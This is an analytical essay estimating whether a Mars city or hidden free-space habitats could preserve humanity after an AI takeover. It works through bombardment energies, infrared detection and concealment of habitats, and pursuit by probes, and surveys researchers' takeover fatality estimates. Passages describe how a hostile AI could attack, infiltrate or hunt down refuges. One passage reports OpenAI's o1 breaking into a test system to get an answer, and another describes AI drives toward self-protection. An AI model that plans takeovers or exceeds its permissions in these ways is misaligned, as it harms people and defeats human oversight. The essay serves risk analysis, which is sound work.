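A city on Mars is easier to damage than one on Earth because it has to hold its air in. At the pressure people are used to, the air pushes outwards on every square metre of wall with the force of a ten-tonne weight on Earth, and there is almost nothing outside to push back. In a hall of 1,000 cubic metres, a hole 3.5 centimetres wide would take about an hour to halve the pressure, which is plenty of time to find and patch it, but a hole a metre wide would halve it in less than five seconds.

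Anything that arrives from Earth without braking brings a lot of energy with it. An object's energy of motion is:

E = ½ m v²

A ship taking the route that needs the least fuel would hit Mars at about 5.7 kilometres per second, including the speed it gains from the planet's gravity. At that speed, each kilogram carries about 16 million joules, roughly four times the energy of a kilogram of TNT. A 100-tonne ship would strike with the energy of about 390 tonnes of TNT, and the thin Martian air would do little to slow it. One such crash would destroy a district but not a city spread over many kilometres. Doubling the speed would quadruple the energy, so a ship on a faster route would do more damage.

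Asteroids would be far worse. A rock 100 metres across arriving at 10 kilometres per second would release around 17 megatons, more than a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expanding into space makes the destruction of humanity more likely, and one of his main reasons is that anyone who can push an asteroid away from a planet can also push one towards it. He expects settled worlds to grow apart in interests and culture, with no common government to keep the peace between them, and he wants people to give up on colonising space for the foreseeable future.

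Deudney is thinking mostly about wars between human societies, in which Earth would be a target as well as Mars. In a takeover, an AI with Earth's factories could build its own asteroid tugs, but if people had already filled the solar system with them, it might capture a working fleet in its first week and save years. Steering an asteroid takes a long time and is hard to do in secret, and the AI would have simpler ways to attack one city. Deudney's point is most useful as a warning about what people leave in space before they know whether their AI is safe.

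Less violent attacks might suit the AI better, especially if it wanted the city's machines intact. It could land robots far from the city and bring them overland. It could put a transmitter in orbit around Mars to resume the communication that the settlers had cut off, without the light delay from Earth. Or it could send a ship with people in it. The settlers would then have to choose between turning away what might be the last refugees from Earth and letting them in along with anything the AI had sent with them. A city that is serious about isolation has to decide this before a ship arrives.

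### Defending it

The settlers' best advantage is that spacecraft are hard to hide. A large rocket leaving Earth's neighbourhood makes a bright flame, and the ship then coasts along a path that anyone who saw the burn can calculate. A few good telescopes would usually give the city months of warning. If it missed the launch, it would have much less. An object first noticed a million kilometres away would arrive in about four days on the route that uses the least fuel, or in about 18 hours at 15 kilometres per second.

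Interception could take fairly few resources, because the attacking ship's speed would supply the energy to destroy it. A cloud of gravel in the ship's path would hit it with about as much energy per kilogram as the ship would have brought to the city. The AI could respond with decoys, with many small dark objects instead of one large ship, or with ships that changed course on the way. Each of these would take extra resources, though perhaps not many.

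Building underground would protect the settlers better than any weapon. About 18 metres of Martian soil weigh enough to balance ordinary air pressure, so a hall at that depth would be unlikely to burst. Only a direct hit by something large would break it open. The settlers would want several metres of soil overhead anyway, for protection from radiation.

They could also spread out. If there were a hundred shelters and each had an independent 1% chance of survival, there would be a 63% chance that at least one survived. But the chances would be independent only against bombardment. Robots on the ground could search for the shelters one at a time, over decades. Spreading out would also make the shelters less self-sufficient, since they could not each have a chip factory. They would have to trade, which would leave tracks between them.

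The most promising defence is an aligned AI on Mars, meaning one whose goals match those of the people it works for. No purely human defence could keep up with a superintelligence for decades. An aligned AI could run the telescopes and interceptors without tiring, anticipate some of the other AI's plans and help the city's industry grow as fast as Earth's.

The settlers would need a reason to trust their own AI. If people on Earth had known how to build an aligned AI, it would have been more useful there, where it might have prevented the takeover. One careless company could still have caused the disaster while more careful people elsewhere had a method that worked, and a Mars city might have been using that method for years. But the city would be relying for its survival on having succeeded where somebody on Earth had just failed, and if its AI turned out to be misaligned too, it would have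 a takeover of its own.

Even a perfectly loyal AI defending the city would have much less industry to work with than the AI on Earth. With 8,000 times the industry, the AI on Earth could use 1% of its output for the attack and still commit 160 times as much as a city that used half of its output for defence. However, a Starship weighs about 5,000 tonnes at launch and needs several refuelling flights before it can take 100 tonnes to Mars, so the attacker would have to launch hundreds of tonnes for every tonne it delivered. Most of that is cheap propellant, but the defenders would need none of it. In the early years, a well-prepared city with buried halls and a good AI might be able to defend itself. It would have much less chance once Earth's industry had grown a thousandfold, or once the attacker had factories on Mars.

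If an AI is determined to take the city, there is, as a rough guess, a 5% chance that it breaks down before it can overwhelm the settlers and, if it doesn't, a 5% chance that the defences hold permanently. Together these put *s*, the chance that Mars survives once Earth has fallen, at about 10%, which lowers the chance of losing both planets from 10% to 9%. The linked city's 2% is not directly comparable, because it allowed only a 10% chance that the city could live without Earth and ignored attack by spacecraft. If the isolated city also had only a 10% chance of being able to live without Earth, its *s* would be 1%.

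## Free-space habitats that try to hide or flee

An AI on Earth would always know where to find a city on Mars, because the city can't move. A free-space habitat could be almost anywhere in the solar system, and it could leave. *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* (Turchin, 2018) sorts the ways of surviving a catastrophe into resilience, escape into space, and hiding in bunkers, submarines and other shelters on Earth. A free-space habitat might be able to both escape and hide.

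### O'Neill's habitats

In *The High Frontier* (1977), O'Neill described pairs of cylinders, each about 32 kilometres long and 6.4 wide, that could house several million people. Each cylinder would turn about once every two minutes to match Earth's gravity. Mirrors would reflect sunlight through long windows, and building materials would come from the Moon and asteroids. O'Neill had predicted in *The Futurist* (1976) that the new land could eventually cover many thousands of times Earth's total area.

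On that scale there could be thousands of habitats, and an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity would have to find every one. The habitats could also be far away. *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony*, an MIT study from 1976, proposes colonies that have engines and might serve as observatories around the outer planets. Colonies that no longer needed sunlight could eventually leave the solar system.

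Large habitats would take decades of spending at the level of the Apollo programme. Curreri's NASA paper, *A Minimized Technological Approach towards Human Self Sufficiency off Earth*, suggests that the smallest independent community would be more like a homestead than a city, and describes one for a single family. Homesteads would be cheaper and harder to find than large habitats, but a family could not make its own computer chips.

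### Seeing a habitat by its heat

All the energy a habitat uses ends up as heat, which it must radiate into space to avoid overheating. More efficient machines don't solve this problem. *Technosignatures in the Thermal Infrared* (2019) points out that computers now use several orders of magnitude less energy per calculation than in the 1960s, yet their total energy consumption has grown by several orders of magnitude. *Infrared Monitoring of Nuclear Power in Space* considers using a telescope on a mountain in Hawaii to detect reactors on satellites by their heat.

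Consider a habitat that gives off 1 gigawatt, enough for 50,000 people at 20 kilowatts each. That is about twice what an average American uses, but at 30 AU, roughly Neptune's distance, sunlight is 900 times weaker than at Earth and crops would need lamps. By the time the heat has travelled a distance *d* of 30 AU, or 4.49 × 10¹² metres, it has spread over a huge sphere:

F = P / (4πd²) = 10⁹ / (4π × (4.49 × 10¹²)²) ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ watts per square metre

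Infrared astronomers measure brightness in janskys. One jansky is 10⁻²⁶ watts per square metre per hertz, and a microjansky (µJy) is a millionth of that. Dividing the heat by the frequency of light with a wavelength of 10 micrometres, 3 × 10¹³ hertz, gives about 13 µJy. This estimate is slightly too high, because a surface at room temperature spreads its heat over a wider range of wavelengths. Planck's law, which describes that spread, gives about 9 µJy at 10 micrometres and 12 µJy at 12 micrometres. At 3 AU, a tenth of the distance, the habitat would look 100 times brighter.

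The James Webb Space Telescope is extremely sensitive but sees only a tiny patch of sky at a time. NASA's WISE satellite mapped the whole sky, much less deeply:

| Telescope | Faintest source it can reliably detect | Habitat at 3 AU | Habitat at 30 AU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb at 10 micrometres, exposure of about 3 hours | 0.5 µJy | 880 µJy | 9 µJy |
| WISE at 12 micrometres | 1,000 µJy | 1,200 µJy | 12 µJy |

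WISE might barely have detected the habitat at 3 AU but would have missed it by a wide margin at 30 AU. Webb could detect it at 30 AU if it were pointed at the right place. Webb's infrared camera would need about 64 million pictures to cover the whole sky. A source of 9 µJy needs an exposure of about 35 seconds, so one Webb would take about 70 years, plus the time to turn to each new patch. A thousand Webbs could finish in about 15 months, even if each turn took ten minutes.

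An AI would do better to build a telescope designed for surveys. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) counts only three missions that have mapped the whole sky in the mid-infrared, so today's maps are a poor guide to what a serious search could find. *Concepts for future missions to search for technosignatures* (2021) proposes a survey telescope about 3 metres wide, covering wavelengths up to at least 100 micrometres. For scale, it mentions Herschel, a European infrared telescope of similar size that cost about a billion dollars. With self-replicating industry, an AI could build thousands of such telescopes.

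Astronomers already search this way for alien Dyson spheres. *Project Hephaistos* (2026) reports Webb observations of two candidates from an earlier search. Distant candidates are hard to confirm because dust around a star or a very red object behind it can produce the same signal. A habitat in the solar system would be easier to recognise because it would appear to move against the stars as Earth orbits the Sun. At 30 AU, it would shift by a few arcseconds an hour, which Webb could easily measure.

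Reflected sunlight would also reveal a habitat closer to the Sun. One of O'Neill's cylinders at 3 AU would reflect about as much light as a dark asteroid 16 kilometres across, and amateur astronomers photograph asteroids that faint.

A small habitat has a much better chance of hiding. At 30 AU, anything that gave off less than about 60 megawatts would be too faint for Webb to detect, even in a three-hour exposure. That much power could support 3,000 people, but a city of a million would give off 20 gigawatts. Settlers would therefore have to choose between a community large enough to run a whole industrial economy and one small enough to hide, unless robots did most of the work with very little power.

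### Ways to hide the heat

A colder surface gives off less heat at the wavelengths where Webb and WISE are most sensitive. But each square metre also sheds much less heat in total, so the surface has to be larger. If σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), the area needed is:

A = P / (σT⁴)

| Surface temperature | Heat shed per square metre | Area needed for 1 gigawatt |
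|---|---|---|
| 293 K (20°C) | 418 watts | 2.4 km² |
| 50 K | 0.35 watts | 2,800 km² |
| 21 K | 0.011 watts | 91,000 km² |

A radiator at 50 K would be invisible at 10 micrometres. The builders would have to keep it edge-on to the Sun, because even at 30 AU sunlight would warm a dark sheet facing it to about 60 K. The habitat would still emit its gigawatt of heat, mostly at wavelengths around 60 to 100 micrometres. Seen from 30 AU away, it would have a flux density of about 80 µJy at 100 micrometres, too faint for Herschel to pick out. Cold radiators would therefore hide a habitat well from the telescopes built so far, but perhaps not for long from an AI that built better ones.

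The science-fiction blog ToughSF's *permanent and perfect stealth in space* (2018) considers a spacecraft with a surface at 21 K, observed by a sensor that can detect 10⁻¹⁹ watts per square metre. Its simplest formula gives a detection range of about 332,000 kilometres for one square metre of that surface. For a gigawatt of radiated heat, the same formula gives about 670 AU, however cold the surface is. The blog warns that this method is unreliable because detection depends on the strength of the signal relative to the background noise. Still, the difference in range shows why a cold surface that hides a small spacecraft may not hide a town-sized habitat.

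The same blog's 2016 design, the hydrogen steamer, would absorb heat with liquid hydrogen instead of radiating it. A kilogram of liquid hydrogen can take in about 4 million joules as it boils and warms to room temperature. A 1-gigawatt habitat would use 250 kilograms a second, or about 8 million tonnes a year. This might work for a short voyage, but not for a permanent home.

Burial in an asteroid is more promising, because the asteroid is already warm. A dark one 10 kilometres across at 3 AU absorbs about 12 gigawatts of sunlight and radiates it as heat. A habitat inside would add 8% to that heat, and an observer could easily mistake the result for a slightly larger asteroid. Rock conducts heat so poorly that a chamber 2 kilometres wide would lose only a few megawatts through its walls, so the settlers would have to pipe the rest to just below the surface and spread it evenly. A comet 5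 kilometres across at 30 AU would be a worse choice, because the habitat would warm its surface to about 120 K and frozen carbon dioxide would boil off in a visible cloud.

An AI could search for buried habitats by sending a probe to each large asteroid. The asteroid belt has roughly 10,000 asteroids at least 10 kilometres across, and a one-tonne probe for each would fill only about a hundred Starships. If the AI needed metal, it would be visiting these asteroids anyway to mine them.

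The settlers could also release their heat at wavelengths that nobody was monitoring. In 2025, researchers at Zhejiang University made a film that hides a spacecraft in several infrared bands and sheds its heat at wavelengths of 13 to 25 micrometres, according to Nanowerk (2025). This would help hide the spacecraft from telescopes on the ground, because Earth's atmosphere blocks much of that range, but the space telescopes Webb and WISE could both observe in it.

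Alternatively, mirrors could direct the heat into a cone pointing away from Earth. A cone reaching 10 degrees either side of its centre covers less than 1% of the sky but would need an opening of about 80 square kilometres, and a narrower cone would need larger mirrors. The side facing Earth would also have to stay cold. A contributor to the Physics Forums thread *How far could we detect a rocket in space?* warns that the heat pumps for this create more heat, since generating each watt of power produces four watts of waste heat.

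In *necro about stealth in space split from some unknown thread*, on a forum for the spaceflight game Kerbal Space Program, a poster suggests scattering sensors around the solar system to find a habitat that directs its heat into a cone. If a hundred sensors were in random directions from the habitat, there would be a better than even chance that at least one was in the cone. If the cone pointed away from the Sun, the sensors would first have to travel out past the habitat, so the habitat might stay hidden for decades.

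### A thousand habitats

None of these methods has to work every time if there are enough habitats. If each of *N* habitats has an independent chance *p* of being missed, the chance that the AI misses at least one is:

P(at least one missed) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 1,000 habitats independently had a 0.1% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one would survive is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. This is the best argument for free-space habitats over a single city on Mars, since humanity would probably survive even if each habitat had very little chance.

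The argument fails if the AI searches systematically, because the habitats' chances of escaping detection are then correlated. A survey telescope that can detect a gigawatt at 30 AU will find nearly all the habitats of that kind, while one with a blind spot, such as the far infrared, may miss all of them. Suppose the 0.1% is the chance that the AI's search has a blind spot that hides every habitat. The AI would still miss one habitat per takeover on average, but it would miss all 1,000 in one takeover out of a thousand and none in the others. The chance that anyone survives would fall from 63% to 0.1%.

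Using different hiding methods would help somewhat. If the habitats used ten methods, each with an independent 0.1% chance of defeating the search, the chance that at least one worked would be about 1%. Adding another hundred habitats that used the same methods would not change that chance.

Even if the chances were independent, the AI could search twice. Each habitat would then have a one-in-a-million chance of escaping both searches, and the chance that any of the 1,000 did so would again be about 0.1%.

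The AI would have clues besides heat. People would have to build the habitats before the takeover, so Earth's computers would probably hold their designs, orbits and lists of suppliers. Any habitat the AI captured might have records of its neighbours. A habitat would be much safer if it had never traded with the others and its people had either moved it without telling anyone or built it in secret far from Earth. Such secrecy would be hard to maintain if the habitats shared an industry.

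*Space settlement and the time of perils* makes a stronger case for such communities than the 63% calculation does. Rendall expects that some groups would leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, or specifically to preserve humanity, and would work hard to avoid contact. They would differ from one another, so a single search might miss some of them, and only a minority would have to survive.

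### Outrunning a pursuer

A habitat that can't hide might flee. If it travels at speed v₁ for a time *T* before anything follows it, its lead is v₁T. A pursuer at speed v₂ closes that gap at v₂ − v₁, so the chase lasts:

t = v₁T / (v₂ − v₁)

A habitat that left at 20 kilometres per second with a 50-year head start would be about 211 AU away, seven times as far as Neptune. Voyager 1, which is slightly slower, has covered about 170 AU since 1977. A pursuer at 100 kilometres per second would catch the habitat in 12.5 years (20 × 50 / 80), about 264 AU from their starting point. To stay ahead for a thousand years with the same head start, the habitat would have to travel at about 95 kilometres per second. These calculations leave out the Sun's gravity, which would slow the habitat a little more than the pursuer.

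A pursuing probe could be much lighter than a fleeing habitat, so it would need far less energy to launch. A habitat for 10,000 people that NASA studied in 1975 weighed about 10 million tonnes, most of it radiation shielding. Bringing that mass to 20 kilometres per second takes at least 2 × 10¹⁸ joules, the output of a 1-gigawatt power station over 63 years. A one-tonne probe at 100 kilometres per second, much faster than any spacecraft has yet left the solar system, needs about 5 × 10¹² joules, which the same station produces in less than an hour and a half. With the energy the habitat needs to escape, the AI could launch 400,000 such probes. A single hit at the closing speed of 80 kilometres per second would release as much energy as about 760 tonnes of TNT.

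The commenter titotal replied to Rendall that a present-day spacecraft needs only about ten years to reach Pluto, so the solar system offers little room to flee. Another commenter, Arepo, was more hopeful about evading lasers, citing an estimate that they work only within about one light-second, or 300,000 kilometres, against anything that can react. But a 10-million-tonne habitat would react slowly, and a probe can correct its course all the way to the target.

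Flight works better when the pursuer doesn't know where to go. A 1-gigawatt habitat travelling at 20 kilometres per second would be too faint for Webb to see after about 29 years. If it had also secretly changed its sideways velocity by 1 kilometre per second, it would be more than 10 AU from its expected position after 50 years, but a pursuer with a telescope like WISE's would detect it only within about 3 AU. The AI could respond with a larger telescope. One with a mirror ten times as wide as Webb's could see the habitat about ten times as far away, a distance the habitat would take almost 300 years to reach.

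The habitat would have to do most of its accelerating before anyone was watching, because its engines would be far brighter than the habitat itself. On LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, the user 142857 suggests escaping the solar system before the AI arrives, but considers this viable only if advanced AI is a long way off. To have a 50-year head start on a takeover in 2050, a habitat would have had to leave in 2000. If the AI took decades to build fast probes, the head start would be longer, but people would still have to build the habitat first.

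*How to survive in an AGI cataclysm*, another online post, recommends distance mainly against an AI that is not hostile to people but wants the atoms they are made of. Such an AI might use up Earth and then stop before it reached the most distant habitats. A commenter objected that being harmless is not enough, because people kill plenty of ants. The commenter argued that people would be safe only if they were useful to the AI or if killing them took more resources than they used. A small, distant habitat comes closer to meeting the second condition than a city on Mars does, because it uses very little and the AI would have to chase it a long way.

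Turchin estimates that plans for surviving a catastrophe have about a 1% chance of success, compared with 10% for plans to prevent one. The 1% is a personal estimate for catastrophes of every kind, so it is only a loose guide to surviving an AI takeover. Turchin also thinks space offers very little protection against an AI that can travel along communication lines. An earlier version of Turchin's roadmap, *plan of action to prevent human extinction risks*, adds that settlements would be vulnerable to radio-controlled missiles. A silent habitat would keep an AI from arriving over communication lines, but it would still be vulnerable to missiles.

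If many self-sufficient habitats used different hiding places and a few were already leaving the solar system, a 10% chance that at least one would permanently escape a determined AI seems reasonable. With the same 5% chance as before that the AI breaks down first, the chance that the refuge survives once Earth has fallen (*s*) is about 15%, and the chance of losing everyone falls from 10% to about 8.5%. If there were only a 10% chance that any of the habitats could live without Earth, *s* would be 1.5%. Even that may be too high, because the habitats that are easiest to hide are the least able to make their own chips.

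## AI disasters that might stop at Earth

An isolated city on Mars would probably lose in the end to an AI that tried to take it and could keep Earth's industry growing. A settlement has its best chance if the AI is destroyed by the disaster it caused, stops working because nobody is left to repair its power stations, or has no reason to go to Mars. In many of these cases, however, people on Earth would survive too, and humanity would carry on even without the settlement.

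### Disasters that end the AI too

Garrett fears that AI could start a nuclear war, which would destroy the machines along with the civilisation that built them. This is the kind of AI disaster that a city on Mars could most easily survive, though it would not be a takeover, since nobody would control Earth afterwards.

Such a war would probably not kill everyone on Earth, though. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation describes how he and two colleagues looked for ways an AI could exterminate humanity, assuming it would try. They concluded that even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear weapons, the explosions would not reach everyone, because people are too numerous and live too far apart. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all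 the farmland. A few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI starts a nuclear war, and a 1% chance that such a war would kill everyone on Earth. The chance of extinction is then 0.1%. If a self-sufficient city on Mars had a 90% chance of surviving once Earth had fallen (*s* = 90%), it would cut the risk to 0.01%. That *s* is far higher than the roughly 10% the same city would have against a determined AI, but the city lowers the risk to humanity by only 0.09 percentage points.

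An engineered pandemic is more dangerous. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but Vermeer's team thought that a combination of germs could probably kill nearly everyone it infected. The AI's main difficulty would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves. Few communities would be as isolated as a city on Mars, but remote islands, submarines and bunkers already offer some of the same protection. If the AI had stopped working too, the people sheltering there could come out once the germs had run out of hosts.

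The case for Mars is stronger if an AI releases greenhouse gases. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer's team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, could make all of Earth too hot for people. The gases would keep heating the planet after the AI had broken down, and a self-sufficient city on Mars could outlast them, unlike most bunkers.

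After a war or a plague, even a city on Mars that was not self-sufficient could help humanity recover if its people could return to Earth. That would require fuel made there, ships able to land on Earth and enough people to start again. If each ship carried 100 people, moving 3,000 would take 30 flights.

All this assumes that the AI also stops running on Mars. If the city used the model that started the war, destroying every data centre on Earth would leave the copies on Mars running.

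### An AI that still needs people

An AI might also seize Earth and then be unable to run it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing organisation METR, proposed a test for this in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, which is whether the world's AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. They would have to repair the power stations and data centres, and eventually mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and make chips from them. An AI that killed everyone before it could do this would eventually stop working too.

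Cotra thinks AI will probably pass this test within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of passing within 20 years, and his middle estimate is 50 years. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Lee points to delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago and still haven't. He also doubts that AIs would have enough of the knowledge that isn't written down. If everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks, he says the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could learn the rest by trial and error. She guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to sustain them.

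The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects AI to need people for a much shorter time. Luisa Rodriguez reports that he thinks superintelligent systems could convert car factories to make robots and create a robot economy within months.

These dates leave a Mars city little time to benefit. Under Cotra's forecast, AI would probably no longer need people by 2036. Even Lee's middle estimate, about 2076, is only a few years after 2071, the earliest that Musk's city might be self-sufficient. The dates are also linked, because a small city on Mars would need much the same robots and automated chip factories that would let an AI do without people.

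An AI that lost its human workers too early might take a long time to fail. It would start with all the chips already on Earth. If a tenth of the working chips broke each year, 35% would still work after ten years and 12% after twenty. Homes and offices would no longer need electricity, and solar panels can run for decades with little maintenance. The AI could therefore seize power before it knew how to make chips, as long as it learned within a few decades.

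A careful AI would avoid this risk by keeping people alive to run the mines and factories. It might have them wear cameras and earpieces so that it could tell them what to do, an arrangement that Cotra and Lee discuss. Lee hopes people would refuse, but refusing would be hard if the AI controlled their food. The same workers could build rockets, so a settlement on Mars would face the same threat as in any other takeover where the AI survives.

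The city would do better if the AI miscalculated. But a settlement that made its own chips would have what a failing AI needed. The AI might still have working rockets during the first few launch windows, and it could offer the settlers almost anything for their help. A rough guess is that such an AI has a 50% chance of failing before it learns to live without people. If an isolated, self-sufficient city survives 90% of the time when the AI fails and 10% of the time when it recovers, its overall chance of survival, *s*, is 50%.

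Some people on Earth would probably survive too. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could exterminate humanity only if it set out to, controlled the necessary weapons or factories, persuaded people to help while hiding its plan, and could keep operating without them, because it would have to track down survivors after society collapsed. An AI that failed for lack of workers would be bad at finding survivors, and the people it missed would have air, soil and the remains of every factory.

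### Why an AI would come to Mars

A superintelligence that did not need humans could reach Mars but might not go. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) gives reasons to doubt that it would stay away. He argues that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their makers explicitly counteract these tendencies. For example, an AI whose only goal is to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and none if someone switches it off.

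The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this argument in 2012. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, both men's reasoning implies that time, space, matter and energy are useful for almost any goal, because an AI can turn them into extra hardware, backups and protection. So even an AI that cared only about Earth might want material from Mars to defend it.

An AI that wanted as much computing as possible would gain little from Mars itself, which has about a three-millionth of the Sun's mass. But it would eventually take the Sun apart, leaving Mars dark. *On Eating the Sun*, a 2025 online essay, calls the Sun the most "nutritious" thing within easy reach, because the amount of computing that matter can do depends on its mass and energy.

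The settlers would give the AI a more urgent reason to come. Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. He thinks killing them would be easier than monitoring everything they did. The AI would have especially strong reason to attack a well-defended city, because the chip factory and loyal AI that gave the city some hope of resisting could also help the settlers build a rival.

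Carl Shulman, replying to Soares, thought that monitoring each human with several superintelligent police would take few resources compared with keeping that human alive. A Mars city might survive under this monitoring, with the AI's guards in its computers and factories, but it would not be a refuge from the AI.

### What it would cost to spare people

Some optimists argue that the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, tries to refute them. Imagine an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To keep a planet lit, it would have to leave a gap. If R is the planet's radius and d its distance from the Sun, the fraction of sunlight that the AI gives up is:

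f = πR² / (4πd²)

Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to spare that light to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that is no reason to expect him to pay. Mars is smaller and further from the Sun, so its share is about 5.5 × 10⁻¹¹, or $9 of Arnault's fortune. An AI that won't spare Earth's sunlight because it doesn't care about people is unlikely to spare Mars's smaller share.

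Yudkowsky doesn't expect people to be able to buy their sunlight from an AI. The law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but it assumes that both will continue to exist. Horses had no such guarantee when cars arrived, because their work was no longer always worth the cost of their hay. A Mars city would have to sell the AI something worth more than what the AI could make from the same resources.

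He also doesn't expect the AI to be easygoing. If an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would consider it a failure and build another. He cites a hacking test in which OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to attack a computer that had failed to start. The model broke into the system running the test, started the target itself and got the answer from it. Companies reward this persistence because it solves hard problems. This makes it less likely that an AI that took over Earth would be content to stay there.

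He claims only that the size of the solar system won't protect people from an AI that doesn't care about them. Many of his critics think such an AI might care a little. In the comments on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a copy of the essay, one reader objects that people would only be asking to keep what they already have. The reader compares this to Arnault taking over your $77-a-year company, building it into an empire and then hearing you ask for the $77 as a pension.

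Another commenter compares Earth to a national park, and a third replies that parks account for a smaller share of a country's wealth than of its land. By that reasoning, Mars would make a better park than Earth, because the AI would have all its factories on Earth.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the most detailed case for human survival in a reply to Soares. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment or respecting gods they doubt exist. Even a tiny preference for keeping people alive, or for killing them, could therefore matter more to an AI than the resources it would gain. Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%.

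Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as aligning it completely. An AI that cared about something like humans might replace them with a version it preferred. But he isn't certain, and allows that humanity might get a small future on "a spare asteroid". Christiano's fractions are less reassuring if the AI always wants more. If it could reach several billion galaxies, leaving humans a billionth of its resources would mean giving up several galaxies.

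In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of killing everyone. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month. He estimates a roughly 70% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to spare people and that this motive would be enough to stop its industry from killing them. A small motive would not be enough if the AI were very impatient or were racing other AIs.

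### Sparing Mars but not Earth

An AI that spared a city on Mars because it gave up very little by doing so would often spare people on Earth for the same reason, and humanity would then survive with or without the city. The city would save humanity from extinction only if the AI killed everyone on Earth and left Mars alone. This is most plausible when only Earth is in its way.

Most of the reasons Christiano gives for an AI to kill people concern Earth. A weak AI might kill billions to win control, or rival AIs might seize everything people need while fighting one another. An AI might also want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. An unarmed city on Mars would be irrelevant to most of this, at least until a losing AI tried to use the planet as a base.

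Waste heat from an AI's industry might also kill people on Earth but spare settlers on Mars. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, nearly all of which becomes heat, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If the AI's industry started at humanity's current rate and doubled its energy use every year, after 13 years it would give off more heat than Earth absorbs in sunlight, and the planet would be at least 50°C hotter. Greenblatt suggests that an AI with a slight concern for people might keep them in shelters while it boiled the oceans. Settlers on Mars would already have shelters, so an AI unwilling to build any on Earth might still leave the settlers alone.

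This protection might not last long. If the AI's industry started at 20 terawatts and doubled every year, it would need the Sun's entire output after about 44 years. That would take about 88 years if it doubled every two years, and about 220 if it doubled every five. By then, the city would survive only if the AI left a gap in its solar collectors for light to reach Mars or supplied the city with power. An AI fighting a war on Earth might turn to Mars much sooner, perhaps at the first launch window after it won. The city could last indefinitely if the AI had no goals beyond Earth, or if it gave human survival just enough weight to spare people when doing so took almost no resources.

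Greenblatt's estimates give a rough idea of how often Mars alone would survive. The third column is a guess:

| Why everyone on Earth dies | Share of takeovers | Chance that Mars survives permanently | Takeovers in which only Mars survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's industry makes Earth unliveable | 15% | 5% | 0.75% |
| The AI kills people to gain or keep power | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| The AI wants people dead | 4% | 0% | 0% |

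Everyone on Earth dies in 24% of takeovers, and a self-sufficient city survives in 3.25%, so *s* is about 14% when everyone on Earth dies. In the other 76%, some people survive on Earth, and Mars could at most offer more freedom than they have. An AI worried about rivals would be unlikely to let the city build its own superintelligence.

Greenblatt's figures may be too hopeful. A commenter on his post put the chance that an AI would care about people even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. If so, far more extinctions would come from an AI whose industry destroyed everything people needed, and *s* would drop towards 5%.

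### What the survivors could do

If an AI still held Earth, the settlers, with an industry thousands of times smaller, could not hope to retake it. Waiting would usually favour the AI. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI with lasting control would not need to hurry, since it would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

The settlers could try to look harmless by giving up advanced computers and staying on Mars, but they would then be defenceless if the AI later decided to attack. It might also insist on inspecting the city. Building a powerful AI of their own might let them defend themselves, but it would give the AI on Earth more reason to strike first. They could also send some people towards the outer solar system. In a few years they could launch ships that were already built, but they probably couldn't design and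 build new ones.

A few more years of survival could also be very useful if the takeover was incomplete. The city could tell resistance groups on Earth what it saw through its telescopes, or send them software from before the takeover. If the AI's rule had an even chance of collapsing in any 20-year period, ten more years of survival would give the settlers a 29% chance of outlasting it. If that period were 200 years, the chance would be about 3%.

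Even without any prospect of rescue, the extra years would be worth having for the settlers. If a million settlers lived three years longer than everyone on Earth, they would gain three million years of life in total. Divided among the eight billion people on Earth, that would be a little over three hours each, so the extra years would be a poor reason to build the city.
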